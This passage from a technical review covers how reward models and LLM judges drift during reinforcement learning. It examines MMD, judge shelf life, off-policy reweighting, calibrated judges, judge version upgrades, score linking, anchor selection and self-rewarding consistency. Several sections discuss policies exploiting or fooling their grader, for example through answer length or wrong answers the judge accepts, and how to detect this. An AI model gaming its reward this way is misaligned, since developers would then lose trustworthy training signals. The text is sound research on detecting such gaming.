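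2. Each model's scores are standardised, by subtracting that model's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in zero point and scale.
3. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different the two sets of standardised scores are. It uses a similarity function k, which equals 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

MMD² = average k among learned scores + average k among gold scores − 2 × average k between learned and gold scores

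If both sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is zero, apart from sampling noise.

In an invented example, the gold model gives half the answers a 4 and half a 6. The learned model gives 90% of the answers about 4.67 and 10% an 8. Both sets of scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so a plot of averages shows perfect agreement. But a policy trained on the learned scores will favour the answers that score 8, even though the gold model gives them at most 6. With the similarity function e^(−d²/2), where d is the difference between two standardised scores, MMD² is about 0.28.

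In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the discrepancy is lowest while the policy writes answers like those its reward model was trained on. It rises again at high KL divergence in every round, even in rounds where the average scores have moved close together. The rise is fastest in the first round.

The measure has a serious gap because its formula ignores which answer received which score. If the learned model gave a 6 to every answer that the gold model gave a 4, and a 4 to every answer that the gold model gave a 6, it would order every unequal pair wrongly and the MMD would still be zero. Pairwise accuracy or Kendall's tau would reveal the problem. The MMD can also be positive when two reward models agree on every comparison, because standardising over all prompts together doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. The measure can therefore supplement a check of rank consistency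 but not replace one.

### Harder comparisons or a worse judge

If a judge's accuracy falls as the policy improves, the judge may be out of date, or the new answers may be harder to compare. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations.

Nine language models answered questions from DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields. On DeepScaleR, the four weaker and mostly older models were right in 17–26% of attempts and the five stronger ones in 42–50%. Each test pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising a model's style. The weak and strong test sets use the same questions.

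The researchers then trained judges on either weak or strong answers. They used three base models, with 8, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate explanations that end in the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer such explanations to ones that end in the wrong verdict. The third method combines the two. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct answer both when it is shown first and when it is shown second, so random guessing scores 25%.

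These are the results for the largest judge, trained with the combined method and tested on new DeepScaleR questions:

| | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Judge trained on strong answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Singh and colleagues define four metrics, each the difference between two cells of such a table. In the formulas, J is the judge, its subscript gives the answers it was trained on, and the subscript of Acc gives the answers it was tested on. The ranges are in percentage points and cover nine judges on DeepScaleR and six on MMLU-Pro.

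| Metric | Formula | Judge above | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | −6.2 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | +5.9 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | −2.9 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | −2.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

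With 2,500 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest values could be noise.

FutureProof is negative for every judge, but it can't show how much of a drop comes from the judge being out of date. The base models, tested before any judge training, also did worse on the strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points on DeepScaleR. Their average drop was 3.5 points, against 3.6 for the trained judges. The base models hadn't been trained to judge older answers, so strong answers are probably harder to judge in themselves.

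RefreshAdvantage separates a failing judge from harder pairs by comparing the old judge with a retrained one on the same pairs. The difficulty is the same for both, so if retraining restores accuracy, the old judge was at fault. On DeepScaleR, retraining raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average.

The sum of FutureProof and RefreshAdvantage is the difference that remains when each judge is tested on the kind of answers it trained on. For the judge in the table, the sum is −0.3 points, so retraining recovered nearly the whole drop. For the Llama-based judge trained with SFT, FutureProof is −4.2 and RefreshAdvantage is only +0.3, so the sum is −3.9.

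A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because the pairs could be too hard or the training method could have made poor use of the new data. In the Llama case, the training method was at least partly responsible. With the same base model, DPO gained 7.0 points from strong answers, and the combined method scored 59% on pairs where the refreshed SFT judge scored 42%.

RefreshAdvantage could be positive even if the old judge is not out of date, because training on strong answers might improve a judge on all answers. BackCompatibility tests this by measuring whether the refreshed judges also improve on weak answers. On DeepScaleR, they did 1.1 points worse on weak answers on average, so their advantage was specific to the newer, stronger answers. On MMLU-Pro, they gained 0.7 points on weak answers and 2.7 on strong ones, so part of the benefit was general.

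Singh and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive update, in which DPO judges trained on weak answers continued training on strong ones. FutureProof moved closer to zero for all three judges, which they interpret as better adaptation, but the accuracy figures suggest less progress for two of them. Ministral-8B's FutureProof improved from −1.6 to −0.4 because its accuracy on weak answers fell. Its accuracy on strong answers stayed at about 55%, compared with 59% for a judge trained on strong answers from the start. Any metric that subtracts one accuracy from another can improve in this way, so developers should also check both accuracies.

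The refreshed 24-billion-parameter judge with combined training was also more accurate on questions from its training set, scoring 81% on new answers to those questions and 71% on new questions. An anchor set that reuses the grader's training prompts will therefore overstate the grader's accuracy on other prompts.

The strong answers in this experiment came from other companies' models, which nobody had trained to satisfy these judges. A policy optimised against a judge may find that judge's particular weaknesses, so accuracy could fall further during training than it did here.

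### Retraining without new labels

Refreshing the judges required labelled pairs of newer answers. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead use the original pairs to retrain the reward model for the current policy.

They point out that, because a reward model usually can't match human preferences everywhere, even unlimited labels for the original policy's answers need not produce the best reward model for what the policy writes later. The proposed correction gives each old pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write its two answers, A and B:

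weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B)

If A has become three times as likely and B twice as likely, the pair counts six times as much.

In theory, with enough data, reweighting produces the best reward model of its kind for the current policy. But the upper bound on the model's error grows with the largest possible weight. When the policy writes kinds of answers that are rare in the old data, a few pairs carry almost all the weight, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

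In the main experiments, models learned to summarise Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the correct scores. Standard training of a 1-billion-parameter policy produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model twice during training raised this to 73.6% (both figures are averages over three seeds). In a single run with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and evaluator, retraining raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

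Much of this gain probably comes from the method's change to the drift penalty rather than from a better grader. The new penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In single-seed tests, standard training scored 59.6%, the new penalty with the old reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement appeared without any change to the grader.

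The weights in the language experiments are also almost equal. To limit noise, the researchers cap the ratio and raise it to the power 0.001. With these settings, a pair gets a weight of at most 1.002 however much more likely it has become, and a pair that has become e^50 times less likely still gets about 0.95. Larger exponents gave no clear trend. The published ablations don't include retraining with exactly equal weights, which would show whether the weighting matters.

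Ackermann and colleagues also do not report how accurately the reward model ranks the current policy's answers in the language experiments. They measure that only in a toy task with two-dimensional actions, where accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves and retraining restores it near the new policy. This supports the explanation, but the evidence that the method repairs the grader for language models is indirect.

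The theory also implies that anchors drawn from the starting policy's answers may make a useful revision of the reward model look like a loss. Apart from sampling error, the original reward model is by construction the one that best fits the original pairs, so a model refitted to the current policy can only match that fit or do worse. Such anchors can't show whether the refitted model is better at scoring what the policy now writes.

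### Tracking the gap between reward and truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge on every answer a policy wrote during training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps of 256 answers each. The judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model by their own company, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key. Before training, they calibrated the judge with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it. They checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key, but the results did not affect the reward.

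The judge's score is a probability, so its average can be compared directly with the share of correct answers. If the average reward is 0.70 and 75% of the answers are correct, the gap is −0.05. An ordinary reward model's raw scores have no fixed zero point, so they can't be compared this way.

The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 throughout training, so the judge was slightly too cautious and did not become more generous as the policy changed. A comparison judge used the same underlying model and calibration procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. Its gap was −0.09 to −0.13.

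An average gap can hide errors that cancel, such as too much credit for wrong answers and too little for right ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report two other measures:

- Calibration error groups the answers by score and averages the distance between each group's score and its share of correct answers. It was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge.
- Discriminative power, measured here as the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, was 0.956 and 0.943.

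The comparison judge's calibration error is nearly twice the new judge's, but the two distinguish correct from incorrect answers almost equally well. GRPO depends more on how a judge ranks the answers within each group than on its calibration. The policy trained with the new judge scored 76.8% on a standard mathematics test, against 75.5% with the comparison judge, a difference within the noise of a single run. The untrained policy scored 72.2%, and one trained on the answer key scored 76.9%.

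Average answer length rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens under the new judge. Growing length is a common sign that a policy is exploiting its grader, but here it was probably part of learning to solve the problems, because length also rose to 1,049 tokens in the answer-key run.

A second experiment changed the tasks and kept the same judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the original policy on only the 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. The gap between the two rose from about −0.05 to +0.11.

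That change probably arose because the calibration, fitted to problems of mixed difficulty, didn't carry over to a set on which 83% of answers were wrong. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted should have grown, but it stayed at 9–10% throughout the run. A gap that jumps when the task mix changes and then stays level suggests a calibration problem, while one that widens during training on a fixed mix is better evidence of exploitation.

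Discriminative power was also lower on the hard problems, at 0.89. The judge may still have ranked answers to the same problem equally well. In a mixed set, a judge can separate many right answers from wrong ones by recognising which problems are easy, but this helps much less when all the problems are hard.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That could correct the level and spread of its scores but not its ranking of the answers, because their calibration formula preserves the order.

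### How far the results carry over

These experiments can identify causes because the correct score is fixed and known for every answer. Wolf and colleagues confirm that a frozen reward model can fail because the policy changed. Singh and colleagues show that part of a judge's loss of accuracy on newer answers comes from the judge rather than from the difficulty of the comparisons. Neither conclusion depends on a particular model size.

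The specific numbers probably depend on model size. A reward model of 70 million parameters failed when a policy of 410 million parameters reached a KL divergence of 200. Even going from 70 to 160 million parameters changed how well the different ways of combining reward models worked. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one high-end GPU for a single seed of a single configuration, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model, so the same study would be expensive at production scale. Agnihotri and Kapoor used larger models but only one seed, and their judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. A policy closer to its judge in ability might find weaknesses that this one didn't.

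Simulated labels are also less noisy than human ones. Ackermann and colleagues always mark the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, so their labels never contradict each other. If the 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong on about 16% of pairs, and a true gain of 4 points in a grader's accuracy would be only 2.7 points when measured against their labels. Developers who rely on human labels therefore need larger samples to detect the same gain, and a reward model trained on noisier labels may recover less.

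The most important difference from real pipelines is that the standard never changes in these experiments, so every disagreement with the gold model or answer key counts as an error. None of them tests a revision that changes which answers count as better.

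## Experiments that change the grader and keep the answers fixed

An experiment can freeze a set of answers and have successive versions of a grader score them. Any difference between the versions' scores then comes from the grader or from chance. Most published experiments of this kind replace an LLM judge with a newer model or edit its prompt. Simulations with gold reward models do the reverse, holding the standard constant while the policy's answers change.

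### Frozen answers and the noise floor

Changing only the judge prompt can move scores from one end of the scale to the other. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Zhu had ChatGPT score eight stored Gemini answers under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. Eight answers are a small sample, but their text stayed the same, so they can't have caused the change. All eight tied under the first and third prompts, so neither version would have given a policy any signal about which answers were better.

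A change in the judge is hard to establish unless the answers are kept fixed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, describes an agent that chose among eleven ways of prompting a model and moved towards those whose answers GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task altered the agent's choices on another. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, although the model name had not changed. Liu attributes the difference to an unannounced update to GPT-4o.

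The evidence for that is weak. Liu reached the model through a third-party proxy, and a re-run through a different service on 27 June found a strong effect again (1.25 over five runs). The exact zeros are also suspicious, because the agent's preferences should shift after every verdict, and a technical fault could produce them. The agent wrote new answers in every run, so the two months' verdicts can't be compared directly. Scoring the same few dozen stored answers in both months would have shown whether GPT-4o's verdicts had changed.

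LLM judges usually generate text with some randomness, so their verdicts can vary even when the answers are fixed. Two versions of a judge have to disagree with each other more than a single version disagrees with itself (the noise floor) before the difference can be attributed to the change of version. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise but leaves a judge's systematic errors in place. When Yang and colleagues had the smallest judge in their study vote one, three and five times on each pair, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.5% to 48.2%, because it mostly repeated the same mistakes.

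### Three judge upgrades on one set of proposals

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, with soundness scores from human reviewers and lists of confirmed flaws. They chose 48 of the proposals as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The judges were three pairs of open-weight models, which they could pin to exact versions. They preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, code and planned analyses for each stage before generating any of that stage's scores.

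The table reports each shift as a number of standard deviations of the judges' scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
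| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Kendall's tau, old against new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Tau, old version run twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Tau, new version run twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

For Qwen, the change is close to a pure shift in the scale's origin. Scores move by almost the same amount on the anchors as on the other proposals, and scores from the two versions agree nearly as well as repeated scores from the same version.

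Gemma's average shift is small, but its shifts on weak and strong proposals are much larger. The new version is stricter than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the judge's ranking of proposals changed, but a judge that kept the same ranking and used a wider scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The tau of 0.51 between the two versions is better evidence, because it is well below the 0.70 and 0.82 found when each version is compared with itself.

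The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the non-anchor proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them. Its average score rose, which would have looked like an improvement in a log of averages. Zhang and Yang found no technical fault. All 252 responses they checked were readable, and the written explanations were specific to each proposal. When the judge had only to list defects, it found more in flawed anchors than in clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas its predecessor had found more in the clean ones. The information was lost in the last step, when the judge turned its assessment into a number. Developers who spot-check a judge's explanations would therefore probably have missed the failure.

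The collapse also depended on the prompt and the task. A reworded prompt with the same meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 code-review tasks, the new version didn't collapse, and its most common score made up only 31% of its ratings.

A low noise floor does not rule out this kind of failure. The collapsed Mistral judge was much more consistent than its predecessor. When Zhang and Yang selected its top 30% of proposals twice, only 2.7% of the selection changed, because nearly all proposals had the same score and the same rule broke the ties each time.

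They also report how much of the top 30% changes between versions, but those figures are less reliable than tau. For Mistral, the main results give 59%, while the noise-floor analysis implies about 34%. For Gemma, the figures are 39% and about 52%. The treatment of ties at the cut-off may explain these differences.

### Disagreement with the old grader is not degradation

Developers who judged the Gemma upgrade by rank consistency alone might have rejected a better grader. The upgrade almost quadrupled the separation between clean and flawed anchors. The new version's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges in the study. Much of the reordering probably corrected old mistakes.

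Some measures of agreement with people can mislead in the same way. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, the average score fell by 133 points. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises large differences in score, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Correlation with the human scores, which ignores a constant offset, was 0.51 before and 0.53 after, so there is no sign that the much stricter version ranked essays worse. Since a constant offset doesn't affect which answers GRPO reinforces, a developer who watched kappa during training would have wrongly concluded that the grader was failing.

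Developers also can't assume that a newer or larger judge is a better one. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges on four datasets with known verdicts. Of 18 comparisons between a model and the next size or release, only two showed a gain in accuracy that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. Accuracy on pairwise comparisons never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next. On PandaLM, a broad set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 judge scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%.

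The direction of a shift is equally hard to predict. Of the five version changes Sunkavalli tested, two made the judge more lenient and three made it stricter. Even within Claude Sonnet, one version change raised scores by 45 points and the next lowered them by 133.

### What changes inside the judge

Changing a rubric's weights mainly affects how a judge turns its assessments into a score, while replacing the judge can also change the assessments. Zhang and Yang tested whether the two versions of the judge differed only in the information they had, by giving both the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, an effect that could be zero. Irrelevant facts in the same format moved the scores at least as much.

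They also had another model compare the explanations from the old and new versions. Among proposals whose score moved by at least one point, the two explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the explanations listed different defects.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested this on papers then under review for ICLR 2027. Upgrading the grader from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn submissions. Between two Gemini versions, the share fell by 53 points on 60 submissions. No paper moved from reject to accept. Repeat runs of a single version on 24 papers changed the verdict for between one and five of them.

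To find where the change came from, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's critiques as well as its own. Replacing the old critique with the new one lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two scorers. For Opus, a 24-point drop remained after the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative wording but keep every technical point. The new Opus critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the old ones. Another model found that the paper's text supported 83% of the new weaknesses and 87% of the old ones, so most of the weaknesses in the longer lists were not invented. The new version had found more to criticise, which differs from applying a harsher scale to the same findings.

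The two Opus versions still disagreed when Guo told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. The old version rated 92% of papers acceptable, and the new one rated 12% acceptable.

Guo's judges also show how a coarse scale can hide a judge's ability to tell papers apart. The form allowed ratings from 1 to 4, and twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. On papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings put a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than guessing. When the same model estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, the figure was 66%. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 51% to 72%. Developers can therefore check whether a finer scale separates the answers before they discard a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

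### Linking old scores to new ones

Developers who want old and new scores on one chart can try to convert one set into the other. The method, called linking, comes from educational testing, where different versions of an exam need comparable marks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that linking needs shared reference points, usually questions that appear in several versions or people who take several versions. Frozen answers serve the same purpose as those people, because both graders score every answer.

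The simplest link adds a fixed number to every old score. A linear map also stretches or shrinks the scale:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

An isotonic map can take any shape as long as the new score never falls as the old score rises. Equipercentile linking matches scores by percentile, so the 70th percentile of old scores, for example, becomes the 70th percentile of new ones. All of these maps preserve the old order, apart from ties that some of them create, provided that γ is positive in the linear map. They can therefore correct a change of origin but can't reproduce a change of order.

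A simple offset works well for averages. Sunkavalli considered a fixed group of essays whose judge changes from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which produces a false decline of 133 points. Anchoring each version to 100 human-scored essays reduced the expected decline to 0.1 points, with a typical error of 6.6 points for any one draw of anchor essays.

Individual scores improve much less. Averaged over the twelve judges, the typical error against human scores was 191 points without correction, 167 with an offset based on 10 anchors, and 160 with an offset based on 100. A linear map reduced it to 154, but the difference from the simple offset could be due to chance. Equipercentile linking did worse (178) because it fitted noise in the anchor sample. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays and from flaws in the human scores.

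Zhang and Yang fitted linear maps from old to new scores on 24 anchors and required each map to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. Both maps failed. For Qwen, the gap went from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.20 in the other direction. For Gemma, it went from 0.06 to 0.74.

Poor anchors partly caused the Gemma failure. The old version had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine a slope. The fitted map was 2.5 × old score − 11.67, which converts an old score of 4 into −1.67. With 40 randomly drawn proposals in place of the anchors, the Qwen map typically removed 76% of the average gap. The Gemma map still missed the two-thirds target in 77% of attempts with 80 proposals.

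Even a linear map fitted on all 220 proposals of a separate pool reduced the standard deviation of the gap between each proposal's old and new scores by less than 8% for either model (from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma). Since a linear map can stretch the scale, this is further evidence that Gemma's change was more than a wider scale.

The figure should be interpreted differently for Qwen, because its gaps were much less repeatable. When Zhang and Yang repeated the scoring, the gaps for individual proposals in the two passes had a correlation of 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of the variation in Qwen's gaps was therefore noise, which no conversion could have predicted. Gemma's gaps were largely a stable property of each proposal that the conversion failed to capture.

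### A test before deployment

Zhang and Yang combine these measurements into a compatibility test that uses about 200 judge calls on the anchors. The steps come in a fixed order because the later measurements are meaningless if the judge has no resolution.

| Step | What triggers it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | One score covers more than half of the answers, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't deploy the new judge |
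| Order | Tau between versions is below the tau of either version with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Origin | The versions disagree about more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Convert the scores, using the anchors |

They set the thresholds by convention and wrote them into a formal rule only after they had seen data from the three upgrades, so the rule's success on those upgrades is weak evidence. They then froze the rule and tested it on two pairs of commercial models.

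GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations. Separation stayed high (3.52 before, 3.11 after), and the two versions disagreed about 12.5% of decisions, so the rule called for conversion. Scoring the 220 proposals confirmed that the decisions had changed, since the two versions disagreed about 33% of them. An isotonic map fitted on the anchors reduced this to 19%. The map did not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because it preserves their order.

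In the second pair, DeepSeek's larger model replaced its smaller one and was more lenient by 0.42 standard deviations. Separation improved from 1.78 to 2.12, disagreement was 16.7%, and the rule again recommended conversion. Zhang and Yang didn't test whether conversion helped in that case.

These trials support less of the test than the table suggests, because the frozen rule contained only the separation and disagreement thresholds, not the order step. If the rule had included that step, the GPT, Qwen and Gemma pairs would have stopped there. GPT would have stopped because its tau on the anchors was 0.85 between versions and 0.89 and 0.92 within them. Mistral would have stopped at the resolution step, so none of the four pairs with repeat runs would have reached the conversion that Zhang and Yang recommend for Qwen and GPT.

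The order step is too sensitive because it tests for any change in the ranking, and with enough answers almost any two versions will differ detectably. The size of the shortfall in tau is more informative. On the larger pool, Qwen's tau between versions was 0.07 below the lower of its two repeat values, and Gemma's was 0.19 below. Developers could set an acceptable shortfall in advance, though no published experiment establishes what it should be.

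### Choosing anchors

The number of anchors needed depends on what they have to detect. In Zhang and Yang's resampling tests, about 24 were enough to reproduce the full verdict on healthy judges, as long as the sample always contained both clean and flawed proposals. With eight anchors drawn at random from the whole set, separation couldn't be calculated in 62% of draws. Detecting the Mistral judge's collapse took at least 40 anchors when separation was the only check. Also checking how often the judge gave its most common score identified the collapse in 84% of draws with 12 anchors and in all of them with 32.

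Results close to a threshold need more data. The GPT pair's disagreement of 12.5% was so close to the 10% limit that smaller samples of anchors led to the same verdict as the full set only about 70% of the time.

Detecting a shift in the average score is easier. In Sunkavalli's data, the change in an individual essay's score between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. With 20 essays, the average change has a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100.

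Adding more anchors doesn't help if they differ from the answers the grader has to score. Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.11 on other proposals) and understated GPT's (0.45 against 0.73). Their hand-picked clean and flawed cases were useful for detecting a collapse but unreliable for estimating how far typical scores had moved. A random sample of ordinary answers is better for estimating that movement.

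Anchors also carry little information when they are easy for every grader to score. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied a related problem in which an anchor is a model whose answers the judge compares with those of every other model. They tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts. The strongest, o3, beat all its rivals on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons didn't help rank the rivals. Mid-ranked anchors produced the rankings closest to those from comparing every pair of models. The researchers add that the best anchor changes as the models being compared improve.

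The reasoning about comparison models should also apply to a fixed set of answers, though the two differ. All but the worst graders will rank an excellent answer above a terrible one, so such a pair can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a modest loss. Pairs whose answers are close in quality to each other and to the current policy's output are more sensitive, and developers need to add new ones as the policy improves.

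Anchors can also become less reliable over time because they may be in newer judges' training data. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of Zhang and Yang's proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. In Guo's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 11 of the already decided papers as recognised and accepted all of them, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. Private or newly written anchors reduce this risk.

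Human labels can drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the average model, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend on other unchanged pairs in the same months reduced this to 0.19 points. When developers collect fresh labels for a revised grader, they should have the same people relabel some old anchors. Otherwise, stricter labellers can make the grader look more generous than it is.

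### From replacing a judge to revising a reward

None of these experiments revised a reward during a training run. If a revision is meant to change the order, keeping the old grader would undo that change, so the order step should cover only the pairs whose order the revision was meant to preserve.

Another difference is that Zhang and Yang ranked different proposals against one another, whereas GRPO compares several answers to one prompt. If a new grader adds a different constant to the scores for each prompt, tau over the whole anchor set falls even though training is unaffected. Developers can avoid this by calculating tau within each prompt and then averaging. Answers to one prompt by one policy are also likely to be closer in quality than proposals by different researchers, so a grader that passes a test on a varied anchor set may still fail to tell those answers apart.

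Linking matters less in training than in evaluation, because GRPO already removes offsets between prompts. In training, a converted score mainly helps people read the log, but it also matters when a pipeline uses a fixed threshold, for instance to decide when to move on to harder tasks. If the grader becomes stricter and the threshold isn't adjusted, the policy will stay on easy tasks for longer than intended.

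Retrained reward models need some different checks. They rarely produce exact ties, so the spread of scores within each prompt is a better sign of a collapse than the number of ties. A reward model may also differ less from its retrained version than two commercial judges differ from each other. In the closest evidence, from Singh and colleagues, retrained judges were about as accurate as their predecessors on older answers, though two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs.

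Keeping the answers fixed also removes the pressure that a policy puts on its grader. Zhang and Yang made one limited attempt to add this pressure by having a model revise 40 proposals over six rounds in response to a judge's feedback. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations. Judges from another model family that took no part in the revision rated these proposals only 0.06 higher than ones revised without a judge's feedback, a difference that could be zero. Zhang and Yang found no sign that the revisions exploited one judge's quirks, but small effects remain possible. The reviser's weights never changed, and six rounds of rewriting put far less pressure on a judge than a reinforcement learning run does.

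## Experiments on rank agreement and on edited answers

Some training pipelines change the grader every round without anyone deciding what the new version should reward. In *self-rewarding training*, the policy ranks its own answers and learns from that ranking, so every update to the policy also changes the grader. These answers have no labels, so several research groups have used agreement between graders instead. Agreement is easy to measure, but both high and low agreement can have several causes.

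### Consistency from one round to the next

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, introduced the previous round's grader as a check on the current one. A round of their method has five steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. It scores each answer by how much more likely training has made it, which is the log of its current probability minus the log of its probability under the starting model.
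3. The previous round's model scores the same five answers in the same way.
4. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings for each prompt. The average over all prompts gives a consistency rate, C = (tau + 1)/2. Without ties, C is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order.
5. The model trains on the best and worst answer to each prompt, using direct preference optimisation.

C determines how far the model trusts its own labels in the last step:

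loss = C × (loss for the pair as ranked) + (1 − C) × (loss for the pair reversed)

This loss trains the model to assign probability C to the top-ranked answer being better. If C is 1, training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores. If C is 0.73, the gap stops growing at about 1, and if C is 0.5, the model learns no preference.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with standard self-rewarding, which treats every label as correct. In the table, M1 is a Llama-3 model fine-tuned on about 3,400 human-annotated examples, and M2 and M3 are the models after one and two rounds of self-rewarding. TopOrder is the share of prompts for which both graders pick the same best and worst answers.

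| | Standard, M1 and M2 | *CREAM*, M1 and M2 | Standard, M2 and M3 | *CREAM*, M2 and M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.22 | 0.46 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| TopOrder | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Newer model's average on five benchmarks | 81.0% | 81.7% | 80.7% | 83.4% |

The Spearman figures, which measure the correlation between the answers' rank positions, are probably rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With five answers and no ties, an average tau of −0.22 rules out a positive average Spearman correlation. On the usual scale of −1 to 1, the four values would be −0.28, 0.54, 0 and 0.90.

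TopOrder matters most directly for training, because the best and worst answers form the training pair. Two random rankings of five answers would share the same best and worst answers 5% of the time. Even with a consistency rate of 0.92, the two graders would have chosen different training pairs for 41% of prompts.

In standard self-rewarding, tau is negative. Noise among equally good answers would bring the average towards 0 but not below it, so M2 must have systematically reversed some of M1's rankings. The reversals could be an improvement, since M1's scores reflect only the changes from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

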